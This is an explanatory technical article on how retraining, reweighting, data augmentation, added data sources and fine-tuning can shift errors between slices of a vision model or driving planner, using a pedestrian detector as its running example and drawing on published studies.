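Alavi's experiments give stronger support for the effect. In one, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, such as a coloured border, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi retrained it with each possible set of cues randomised, and tested it on every combination of misleading cues. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when retraining randomised a cue that had pointed to the right answer while another cue still misled the network. In a version with eight cues, randomising four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

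The losses were smaller when the network had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Alavi put photographed birds on land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. *Peel, Don't Whack* is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses using generative AI to draft proofs and run experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

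### Repairing several shortcuts together

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, assumes that developers know which kinds of shortcut to expect but have no shortcut labels for individual images. It works as follows:

1. For each shortcut, the developers make altered training images in which that cue no longer predicts the class. For UrbanCars, they swap backgrounds in one set and nearby objects in another.
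2. They train one shared network to extract features from all the images, with a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and one more for unaltered images. Each final layer learns from only one kind of image.
3. They train another small classifier to recognise which kind of alteration an image has. They keep its errors from changing the shared network, which might otherwise learn to pick up the shortcuts.
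4. When a new image arrives, this classifier sets how much each final layer contributes to the answer. An image with an odd background relies mostly on the layer trained with swapped backgrounds.

With separate final layers, no single classifier has to learn from alterations that work against each other, as when repainting a photograph makes its watermark stand out more. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the watermark gap to 6.2 points and the carton gap to 10, and also narrowed the texture and background gaps. When the final layers were averaged on ImageNet instead of weighted, the carton gap was 36 points, so the method depends heavily on recognising the kind of shift.

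The UrbanCars result is close to a best case. The developers knew both shortcuts and used exact outlines of the cars and objects to alter the same cues that the test altered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify unlisted shortcuts. They recommend looking for shortcuts first and then applying the method to those found.

Later work has tried to reduce the need for such a list. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars without shortcut labels in training, and *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 71.6% with a different method. Both are large gains over 28.4%, but worst-group accuracy can rise even if accuracy falls on a group with only one misleading cue.

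In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on each cue separately and on both together. They criticised UrbanCars for keeping its cues at a fixed position and size, and varied the size, colour and position of the watermarks in their own images. Their method first trains a model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, then trains a second model of the same design to match the first one's outputs. During this second stage, it hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions that the second model attends to, so that the model cannot depend on one region.

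On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.1 points. The model still did much worse without its usual cues, but accuracy did not fall in any of these three groups. The nine older methods in the same comparison, including JTT and CutMix, changed the three results by at most 0.6 points. These results suggest that amplification may be much smaller in large pretrained networks than it was on UrbanCars.

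Altered images can also introduce errors. In Alavi's bird experiment, randomising only the background gave 93.4% accuracy in the worst group. When 5% of the altered images had the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, that accuracy fell to 63.4%. A team that generates wet-road scenes with an image-editing tool should therefore check a sample by eye for pedestrians that the tool has erased or changed.

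### Detectors and road scenes

All these experiments concern classification, and most of the test images contain pasted-in cues. No one appears to have published a test of whether repairing one shortcut in an object detector strengthens another, or of the same effect in driving footage. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses images closer to road scenes, synthetic ones of four vehicle types in four settings, and found that most standard repair methods failed almost completely. But it tests only one kind of shortcut, the setting, so it cannot show a model shifting to another.

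Detectors use context, but *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings while keeping the object the same, notes that researchers have studied this less in detection than in classification. The benchmark separates cases where the detector proposes fewer candidate boxes from cases where it gives boxes lower scores. This distinction is useful after an update because a new confidence threshold may recover low-scoring boxes but not boxes the detector never proposed.

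A team could test the walking-legs explanation by hiding walkers' legs in otherwise unchanged images and running both versions of the detector. If the explanation is right, the candidate's scores should fall more than the deployed version's. The team should compare scores as well as count misses, because other cues can keep a prediction the same even when its score changes. In Alavi's experiment with eight cues, altering one cue rarely changed the predicted class. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

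The test also needs images that lack both cues, which are rare in ordinary test sets. If 5% of 10,000 pedestrians lack contrast with the road and 5% have no visible walking legs, and the two traits are independent, only about 25 pedestrians lack both cues. Missing one of them lowers recall on that group by four percentage points.

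## How added or reweighted training data moves errors between slices

An update can also harm a slice without changing which shortcuts the model uses. Training fits one set of parameters to all the training images, so giving one kind of scene more influence leaves every other kind with less.

### The training loss as a weighted sum

If a team divides its training images into slices that don't overlap, the average loss over all the images is

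L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₖLₖ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L₁ is the average loss on the first slice, and w₁ is that slice's share of the training images, so the weights add up to 1. Doubling the number of wet-road images raises that slice's weight and lowers all the others, even though the team has not removed any images of wheelchair users. Counting each existing wet-road image twice changes the weights in the same way but adds no new information.

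All the slice losses depend on the same parameters θ, so a step that lowers one can raise another. Training settles where these effects cancel out. If only the slice weights then change, raising one slice's weight cannot lower both that slice's loss and the combined loss on the rest. Parameters that did both would also have given a lower total loss under the old weights, so training would already have found them. This assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which it may not do in a large network, and it applies only to the training images. Adding new images may improve every slice.

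The smallest example of the conflict has one parameter, *t*, and two slices. Slice A has the loss (t − 1)² and slice B has the loss (t + 1)², so the best value of *t* is 1 for A and −1 for B. With weight *w* on A, the total is

L(t) = w(t − 1)² + (1 − w)(t + 1)²

The slope of the loss is 2w(t − 1) + 2(1 − w)(t + 1), which simplifies to 2(t + 1 − 2w). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at t = 2w − 1.

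| Weight on A | Best *t* | Loss on A | Loss on B | Weighted loss | Plain average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.64 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the loss on A by nearly two thirds and almost doubles the loss on B. The weighted loss, which the training software reports, falls throughout. A team whose test images matched the new training proportions would therefore see an improvement, but the average loss would rise on a test set that kept the old, equal proportions.

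### Separate parameters and large models

If each slice has its own parameter, slice A takes 1, slice B takes −1, and both losses are zero whatever the weights. The harm to B therefore came from the two slices having to share *t*.

*Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar case, in which two groups follow straight lines with the same slope but different intercepts, and the model can fit only one intercept. The more data the model gets from one group, the larger its error on the other. The paper also proves that a team can always avoid this kind of harm if it knows which group each input belongs to. The team trains a second model on whichever mix of data suited the harmed group best, uses it for that group, and keeps the original for everyone else.

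Switching to a specialized model suits some of the pedestrian detector's slices much better than others. A car could use a light sensor to detect darkness and switch to a night model, but it cannot switch to a wheelchair model because the detector would have to find the wheelchair user first.

Splitting the data to train a separate model for each group can also waste data. In another of Rolf and colleagues' examples, the same line was correct for both groups, but one group's data was noisier. Adding a little of the noisy data hurt the cleaner group, while adding a lot did no harm. With separate models, the cleaner group would have lost the benefit of the larger amount. Rolf and colleagues recommend giving the noisy examples less weight in that case.

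Slices share most of a detector's internal features, even though its millions of parameters ought to be enough to treat wet roads and wheelchairs differently. If the detector fits every training image perfectly, every slice loss is zero and the slice weights no longer affect where the minimum lies. However, many parameter settings fit the training images, and they do not all work equally well on new ones.

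Rolf and colleagues trained small language models of different sizes to recognise toxic comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims. Added data about other groups sometimes did less harm in larger models, but adding layers increased the harm to some groups, even though the deeper models tended to be more accurate overall. These text models were far smaller than today's, so a large detector might behave differently, but a team can't assume that extra capacity will protect its small slices.

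In their experiment with book reviews, adding reviews of one genre tended to hurt predictions for another only once the model had plenty of reviews from the affected genre, and the losses were small. Before that, the extra data helped. A slice with few training images of its own may therefore gain from images of other scenes.

### A threshold that all slices share

Slices also share a confidence threshold, so a slice can lose detections after an update even if the model's scores for that slice stay the same. Suppose the candidate version often mistakes reflections on wet roads for people. To bring false alarms back to their old level, the team raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. A wheelchair user who scores 0.55 under both versions is now missed, which is a negative flip. People walking in daylight mostly score far above either threshold, so the new version misses few of them as a result.

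The team can check whether a changed threshold caused the misses by running the candidate at the old threshold. Any wheelchair users it then detects were missed because of the threshold, and the rest were missed because the scores changed. Rolf and colleagues measured how well their models ranked examples, which does not depend on a threshold, so a changed threshold cannot explain the harm they found.

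Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, examined the effect of one threshold on patients in intensive care. For each ethnic group, they compared the share of patients a model predicted would have an outcome with the share who had it. If the model predicts the outcome for 30% of a group and only 20% have it, at least 10% of its predictions must be wrong. Groups with a large gap had lower accuracy, partly by definition, since the gap is part of the error. The gap is still a useful warning because it is easy to compute.

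Calibration adjusts a model's scores after training so that, for example, about 70% of cases scored 0.7 are positive. In the same study, combining calibration with added data improved accuracy for the groups more than either did alone. For a detector, separate calibration or thresholds for each slice would again require knowing the slice before finding the person.

### Adding data for one group at a time

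Bertran and colleagues measured how such updates move errors between groups. They ran the CIFAR-10 experiment discussed earlier on CelebA and Waterbirds as well. CelebA contains over 200,000 portraits, and the model classified whether each person was blond. The groups were the four combinations of hair colour and a binary gender label in CelebA, and of bird type and background in Waterbirds.

As before, the team trained the first model on 40% of the training images and the second on those plus all the remaining images of one group. They averaged the results over every choice of group. For CIFAR-10, they added two classes at a time.

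They trained the first model in two ways. Ordinary training on CelebA gave accuracies from 37% to 99% across the four groups. Group-robust training gave accuracies from 90% to 94%. It keeps an adjustable weight for each group and repeats two steps:

1. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.
2. Raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses, while keeping every weight above a small minimum.

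In the one-parameter example, this gives t = 0 regardless of how many images each slice has, because the larger of the two losses is smallest there. For each update, the table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the group that lost the most.

| Dataset | First model | Ordinary update | Group-robust update | Group-referenced update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | −4.7 | −7.9 | −1.5 |
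| CelebA | Group-robust | −48.3 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | −3.7 | −5.8 | −3.6 |
| Waterbirds | Group-robust | −15.1 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | −7.7 | −6.5 | −5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Group-robust | −11.1 | −6.1 | −5.8 |

The 48.3-point drop reversed an earlier repair. Group-robust training had brought accuracy in every CelebA group to at least 90%. After an ordinary update with more data, the worst-hit group was between 42% and 46%, not far above the 37% that ordinary training had originally given the worst group. The ordinary training loss does not reward equal accuracy across groups, so the repair lasted only until the training method changed. If the pedestrian-detector team had repaired its wheelchair slice with group-robust training, a later wet-road update with the ordinary loss could undo that repair.

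The loss depended on which group received the extra images. The worst-hit CelebA group lost 61.0 points when the added images showed men who were not blond, and 33.9 when they showed blond men. On Waterbirds, the loss was 25.7 points after adding landbirds on land and 5.1 after adding waterbirds on land, an unusual combination that discourages the model from relying on the background. Real updates rarely add data for only one group, so the experiment is closer to a stress test than to normal practice. Some of the changes would have occurred without new data, because retraining with a different random seed also moves errors.

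#### The group-referenced objective

The last column of the table shows Bertran and colleagues' own method. It works like group-robust training, but it compares each group's loss with the loss the old model had on the same group:

change for group g = L_g(new model) − L_g(old model)

Training then minimises the largest of these changes, so the group that has improved least, or got worse, has the most influence.

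In the one-parameter example, suppose the old model had *t* = 0.4, with losses of 0.36 on A and 1.96 on B. Group-robust training would move *t* to 0, which helps B but raises the loss on A from 0.36 to 1. The group-referenced method would leave *t* at 0.4, because any move would push one of the losses above its old level. The group-referenced method prevents regressions, but it keeps the old model's imbalance unless the new data makes it possible to help every group.

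The CelebA results follow this pattern. Starting from the ordinary first model, the group-robust update raised the most improved group by 53.1 points on average and lowered the worst-hit group by 7.9. The group-referenced update raised the most improved group by 24.2 points and lowered the worst-hit group by 1.5. In the worked example, recall at night on wet roads has to rise from 70% to at least 80%, so a team that used only the group-referenced method might prevent harm to wheelchair users but miss that target.

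Neither method was better in every case. When the first model was group-robust, a group-robust update did slightly less damage on Waterbirds than the group-referenced one. Both methods need group labels, so neither protects against the unlabelled shortcuts described earlier.

Bertran and colleagues also tried comparing the old and new losses on each image instead of each group. On CelebA, this did little better than an ordinary update, and the worst-hit group still dropped 41.1 points. They suspect that avoiding new errors on training images does not reliably carry over to new images.

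### How data augmentation harms some classes

A team can shift errors between classes without collecting any new data. Data augmentation creates altered copies of training images, for example by cropping them at random, and it usually raises average accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained many networks on ImageNet and varied how small the random crops could be. As the minimum crop size fell from the whole image to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 62% to 40% on "academic gown" and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider".

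They argue that cropping makes some labels false but not others. A small crop from a photograph of an academic gown may show only the hat, yet the training label is still "academic gown". They prove that a model able to fit such mislabelled crops perfectly must give wrong answers, so extra capacity doesn't make the problem easier to avoid.

Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small, also helped some classes and hurt others, although it does not alter the images. The effects varied greatly with the network's design. With 95% confidence, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of classes in an older network, ResNet-50, and 0.1% in the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. Weight decay failed to improve 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50 and 78.8% in ConvNeXt-Tiny.

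The harm can also carry over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise plants and animals in iNaturalist. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used random crops. A team that builds its pedestrian detector on a downloaded network may inherit such a weakness without using the augmentation that caused it.

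Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each image has one official label, even if it shows several objects or could reasonably belong to two classes. On the official labels, the 50 worst-hit classes lost about 5 points of accuracy under strong cropping. Accepting any label that human reviewers had judged correct reduced the loss to about 1 point. On these corrected labels, accuracy for "barn spider", the best-known example of harm, was highest with the strongest cropping.

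Some of the harm was real, however, and Kirichenko and colleagues trace it to pairs of classes that look more alike after cropping. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel, so the model learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, and accuracy on "wheel" drops. To protect "wheel", a team therefore has to change how it crops cars. Balestriero's group had earlier tried not augmenting the harmed classes. The table compares the two approaches.

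| Cropping used in training | Accuracy, all 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the harmed classes, strong for the rest | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes that gained most false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Exempting the harmed classes made them about 11 points worse. Adjusting the crops of the classes that the model wrongly predicted in their place improved the harmed classes by 2.4 points and hardly changed the average.

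Something similar could happen in a street scene if a detector also has a bicycle class and the team adds tight crops of bicycles, some of which show a single spoked wheel. The detector might then label a wheelchair as a bicycle and miss the person in it. The team would need to check the bicycle class's false positives to find the cause, because the wheelchair images in the training set would not reveal it on their own.

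*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports similar class-dependent effects for methods that blend two images, such as CutMix. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduced the growth in the gap between the best and worst classes across five datasets. That gap can shrink because the best class got worse, so interpreting it also requires the accuracy of each class.

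### Data from another source

Teams often find it easier to get a second dataset than to collect more images of the weak slice. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding a second dataset helps, using chest X-rays from four sources and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on X-rays from one hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital plus a second, then tested both models at both hospitals. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell after the addition in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the new data came from one of the two test hospitals. When they kept the total number of training images the same, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

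The likely cause is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of X-rays from one source and 1.3% from another, and networks can identify the hospital from details of the image. After the two datasets are combined, the hospital becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Accuracy should then rise for patients whose hospital suggests the correct diagnosis and fall for the others. Compton and colleagues found both changes in 37 of the 47 cases where the worst group lost accuracy. Discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often, but not always, helped.

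A driving team could create the same problem by buying wet-road footage from a supplier whose images nearly all contain pedestrians. The detector might learn to associate the supplier's camera with people, which would not help it detect a wheelchair user filmed by the team's own camera.

Choosing data sources carefully doesn't always improve accuracy in the worst group. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding data from the three hospitals that a selection rule ranked best raised worst-group accuracy at one hospital from 58.3% to 83.3%. At another, it fell from 75.0% to 50.0%, probably because the groups were small.

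Tan and colleagues tested several selection rules on hospital records in 2026 and found none that worked reliably. The number and share of patients from the target group in the added data did not predict whether that group would benefit, nor did the similarity between the two hospitals' patients. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Sometimes a group lost accuracy even when the extra data came from its own hospital. Each test set had only 400 patients, so the results for the smallest groups are uncertain. A team that buys footage will probably still need to retrain and test the model to learn whether the footage helped a slice.

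### A repair in an object detector

The evidence so far comes from classifiers, but *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repaired an object detector, after finding that detectors did badly on bicycles partly hidden by a person. The paper further trained a pretrained detector in two ways on the 3,252 images containing a bicycle in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The first was plain fine-tuning with the ordinary loss. The second was a slice-weighted version that used group-robust training, with groups defined by an object's class and by whether its image probably contained a partly hidden bicycle.

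| Detector | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.58 | 41.14 |
| Slice-weighted fine-tuning | 33.59 | 47.09 |

The repair clearly improved bicycle detection, and the results hardly varied over three runs. But Zhang and colleagues give no scores for any other class, so we can't tell whether the repair made detection of those classes worse. COCO has 79 other classes, and some rarely appear in pictures with bicycles, so the extra training included few examples of them. The effect on detecting people matters most, because the repaired slice consists of bicycles with a person in front of them. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much detection of the hidden ones improved.

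The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The slice-weighted version used a learning rate five times that of plain fine-tuning, so it may have learned more in the same number of passes. The group weights can hardly have changed during training. Each step multiplied a group's weight by e^(0.00001 × loss), and ten passes through the images in batches of 16 make about 2,030 steps, so a group with a constant loss of 1 would have gained only about 2% in weight. Any benefit from the weighting probably came from the starting weights, which counted every group equally however few objects it contained. Running plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate and scoring both detectors on every class would show how much the weighting contributed and whether detection of other classes got worse.

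## How randomness and forgetting bring back old errors

Some errors that appear after an update are unrelated to the repair. Neural network training starts from random parameter values and goes through the training images in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds will disagree on some cases. Other errors return because the team continued training the deployed model on new images alone, which overwrote some of what it had learned from the old ones.

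### Errors that change without new data

Chance alone can introduce new errors when a model is retrained. In a credit-risk experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained the same simple model twice on the same data. Over 25 such pairs, average accuracy was 70.5%, and more than a fifth of the second model's errors were ones the first model had not made.

Different pairs of models flipped different cases. The number of cases that had flipped at least once grew quickly over the first five pairs, then levelled off at about 800, or 40.5% of the test set. A single retraining therefore reveals only a small part of the cases that are liable to flip. Many of the flipped cases were borderline, but some flipped even though one of the models was very confident. Flipped cases also tended to be ones that a model learned and then forgot during training. In one comparison, this happened an average of 1.77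 times for cases that flipped and 0.56 times for cases that both models got right.

Srivastava and colleagues compared this same-data result with updates that added more, partly mislabelled data. They swapped some labels between cars and trucks in the added CIFAR-10 images. With 30% noise, accuracy improved overall and on both cars and trucks, yet a noticeably larger share of the remaining errors was new. In another test, they removed the digit 0 from a digit-reading task and added images of it labelled as 6. New errors increased on 2, 5 and 9 as well as on 6. Chance cannot explain why the increase was concentrated on the digits that the bad labels made harder to tell apart.

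### How much slice scores vary between trainings

The average score of a large detector changes little from one seed to the next. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors on COCO with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of average precision was 0.06 to 0.15 points. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports a larger spread of 0.82 points around a mean of 51.46 for five training runs on Cityscapes street scenes.

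Scores for parts of the data can vary far more than overall scores. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites a study by Pham and colleagues in which low-level implementation factors alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and the accuracy of a single class by up to 52.4%. These are the largest differences they found, so a typical class would vary less. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports training an image classifier 50 times with the same seed, and attributes 74% to 87% of the standard deviation in its scores to graphics processors not repeating their calculations exactly.

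A few retrainings can also make a model's scores look more stable than they are. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) trained a small detector, YOLO11n, with several seeds. Average precision on medium-sized objects was 0.379, 0.382 and 0.385 in the first three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The next two runs scored 0.326 and 0.359, which raised the standard deviation across all five to 0.0245. Scores for individual classes varied more than the overall score.

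Results vary even more between seeds when the training set is small, as it often is when repairing a model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a detector to small datasets, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. On one dataset, two seeds gave an average precision of about 17 and the third gave 7.

A seed that does well on ordinary test data may do badly on other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognition model with six seeds. Across seeds, word error rates differed by 0.04 points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of speakers. The gap between accents mostly rose and fell with the overall error rate (a correlation of 0.94), while the gap between genders was unrelated to it. A slice score can therefore drop because one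 run was worse for everyone, or because errors moved from one group to another.

### Estimating the baseline for a detector

A team can measure this variation in its own detector by repeating the training that produced the deployed version:

1. Keep the data, code and settings of the deployed version, and train several new models that differ only in their seed.
2. Set each new model's confidence threshold by the same rule as before.
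3. Run the models on the test set and count, for each slice, the pedestrians that the deployed version found and the new model misses.

The table adds invented counts for five such retrainings to the worked example. None of these models saw any new wet-road images.

| Slice | Newly missed in five retrainings | Average | Newly missed by the candidate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight walkers | 118, 131, 109, 125, 122 | 121 | 120 |
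| Night, dry road | 57, 66, 52, 61, 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Night, wet road (repaired slice) | 31, 27, 35, 29, 33 | 31 | 12 |
| Wheelchair users | 14, 19, 11, 22, 16 | 16.4 | 36 |
| All | 220, 243, 207, 237, 230 | 227.4 | 228 |

Over the whole test set, the candidate newly misses almost exactly as many pedestrians as a plain retraining does. The 60 people it newly misses on dry roads at night also need no special explanation. But it newly misses 36 wheelchair users, which is more than twice the baseline average and well over the highest of the five baseline counts. The baseline cannot show which of the 36 would have been missed anyway.

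This comparison can be distorted if the team chose the deployed version because it scored best out of several trainings on the same test set. An average retraining will then look worse than it really is. The candidate is also a single run, so the team should train it with several seeds too. Otherwise it might reject a sound repair after an unlucky run or release an unsound one after a lucky run.

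### Why fine-tuning overwrites old cases

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of new images. It takes less compute than retraining on everything. But fine-tuning on new images alone gives every old slice a weight of zero in the weighted sum of slice losses described earlier.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the deployed version has *t* = 0, where the losses on slices A and B are both 1. Fine-tuning on slice A alone moves *t* to 1, which lowers the loss on A to 0 and raises the loss on B to 4. Stopping halfway, at *t* = 0.5, leaves a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. The training software shows steady improvement because it computes only the loss on A. If an earlier release had fixed slice B, this update would undo the fix. Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting.

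Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, trained a detector on one kind of image after another and measured its recall, the share of objects it found regardless of how it labeled them. Recall dropped sharply on every kind of image except the one it was learning. Adjusting only a small set of parameters preserved more of the old ability, but the detector adapted poorly to the new images.

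Missing labels make forgetting worse. *DuET* (Monga, Chudasama and colleagues, 2025) describes how a detector learns to ignore objects it already knows when they appear unlabelled in the new images, because training treats them as background. In the worked example, if labellers had boxed everyone on foot in the wet-road images but left out wheelchair users, fine-tuning would have penalised the detector for finding wheelchair users.

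### Replay and its limits

Replay puts old data back into the loss. The team stores some of the old images and mixes them with the new ones during fine-tuning. If slice B gets a quarter of the weight of slice A in the one-parameter example, the loss becomes

L(t) = (t − 1)² + 0.25(t + 1)²

The weighted loss is lowest at *t* = 0.6, where the loss is 0.16 on A and 2.56 on B. Without replay, B's loss would have reached 4, but 2.56 is still well above its original value of 1. Keeping B's loss at 1 would require equal weights, and then A would not improve at all.

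Replay can protect only what the team has stored. If 4% of the pedestrians in the old data are wheelchair users, a random sample of 512 pedestrians will include only about 20, and the detector may memorise those 20 and still get worse at finding others. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which images to replay from a stored pool: at random, by lowest recall under the current model, or by largest drop in recall. Either of the last two could favour a small slice that is getting worse, if the pool contains images of it, but choosing by the drop requires recall figures from before the drop.

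Storing old data can also be a problem because of privacy rules and memory use, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues note. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026), which targets microcontrollers, measured 85.3% forgetting after plain fine-tuning and about 49% and 54% with two replay methods, but both methods needed more memory than the devices had. A carmaker that retrains in a data centre has plenty of memory, but may have to delete footage of people in the street.

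### A driving planner updated on seven kinds of scenario

The most detailed recent test of repeated updates concerns driving planners, not perception models. A planner chooses the car's path from a map, a route and the positions of nearby road users. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on recorded driving from the nuPlan dataset. They divided nearly 414,000 training samples into seven groups by driving situation, such as waiting for a pedestrian or standing in traffic, and fine-tuned the planners on one group after another. They started from a version of PlanTF they had trained themselves and the official release of Diffusion Planner.

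They compared four methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters. The second method freezes the original network and trains small added modules called adapters, which make up less than 2% of the parameters. The third and fourth also use adapters. The third adds replay of 512 stored samples per completed group, and the fourth adds gradient projection, which restricts training to changes that should have little effect on earlier groups.

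The main test had 56 simulated 20-second scenarios from the seven groups. To pass, the planner had to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay on the road, drive in the right direction, and make a minimum amount of progress. The closed-loop score, from 0 to 1, also reflects how well it drove.

| Planner and method | Final closed-loop score | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed version (32 passes) | 0.528 | | |
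| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed version (48 passes) | 0.823 | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

After full fine-tuning, PlanTF failed 19 of the 32 scenarios it had passed before, a negative flip rate of 34% across all 56 scenarios. Some of these changes may be chance. Pairs of models trained with the same method but different seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 scenarios. Full fine-tuning changed 23 results, clearly more than that, but replay on PlanTF changed 14, just above the range. The comparison is rough, because full fine-tuning also varied between runs with the same seed and the team did not measure by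 how much.

#### Why open-loop error gave the wrong answer

Open-loop error is the distance between the planner's proposed path and the path the human driver took. The planner's mistakes don't affect what happens next, because the recording continues regardless. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car, so a small early error can put the car somewhere it has never been.

Li, Mao and colleagues ran PlanTF 12 times, using each of the four methods with two seeds and once with the order of the groups reversed. Compared with the deployed version, open-loop error was lower in 6 runs, but closed-loop scores were worse in all 12. A release rule based on open-loop error would have approved those 6 runs. Four of them used the reversed order, which ended with a group that PlanTF had seen in its original training.

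#### Why the usual measure of forgetting missed the loss

Studies of repeated training often report backward transfer, which compares the final score on each group with the score just after the model was trained on that group. It therefore leaves out anything that went wrong earlier. For seven groups, Li, Mao and colleagues split the total change as follows:

change from the deployed version = change by the time each group was learned + (6/7) × backward transfer

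The factor is 6/7 because the model has had no time to forget the last group. Averaged over the 12 PlanTF runs, the closed-loop score changed by −0.130 by the time each group was learned, and backward transfer was −0.007. The total change was −0.135, and almost all of it happened by the time each group was learned, which backward transfer leaves out. In the main runs, the first update alone caused 44% to 93% of the loss up to that point, even though it used a group from PlanTF's original training.

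Backward transfer also offsets losses with gains. Over the 12 runs, earlier groups lost 116 passes and gained 117 after the model had learned them, so the average barely changed.

#### Why the order of updates mattered more than the seed

Changing the seed hardly changed how the methods ranked. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner. Reversing the order of the groups lowered the correlation to 0.41 for PlanTF and −0.03 for Diffusion Planner.

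Much of the effect on Diffusion Planner came from one group, scenes of standing in traffic. Training adapters on this group raised the average open-loop error on the other six groups by about 8 to 10 metres, wherever it came in the sequence. Training on another group afterwards reversed most of that increase, but when this group came last, the increase remained in the final version. Replay therefore beat plain adapters by 0.51 and 0.46 in closed-loop score in the two forward runs, where this group came last, but by only 0.01 in the reversed run.

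This suggests that a team should test every version it might release, not just the last in a series. The evidence on seeds is thinner, since the researchers compared only two, and only in the forward order. The results also cannot show which driving skill was lost, because in five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples belonged to the scenario type the group was named after.

#### How far replay helped

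Replay prevented nearly 99% of the jump in Diffusion Planner's open-loop error when the damaging group came last, but it had no effect when that group came first, because there were no stored samples yet and the team had kept none of the data used before deployment. For PlanTF, replay reduced the losses, but the closed-loop score stayed below the deployed version's in all three runs.

Its success with Diffusion Planner also shrank in a larger test of 630 scenarios, where the replay version scored 0.820 and the deployed version 0.851. The team tested an eighth group, fast driving, which it never used for updates. Open-loop error there rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres despite replay, and more than half of that increase was present after the first update.

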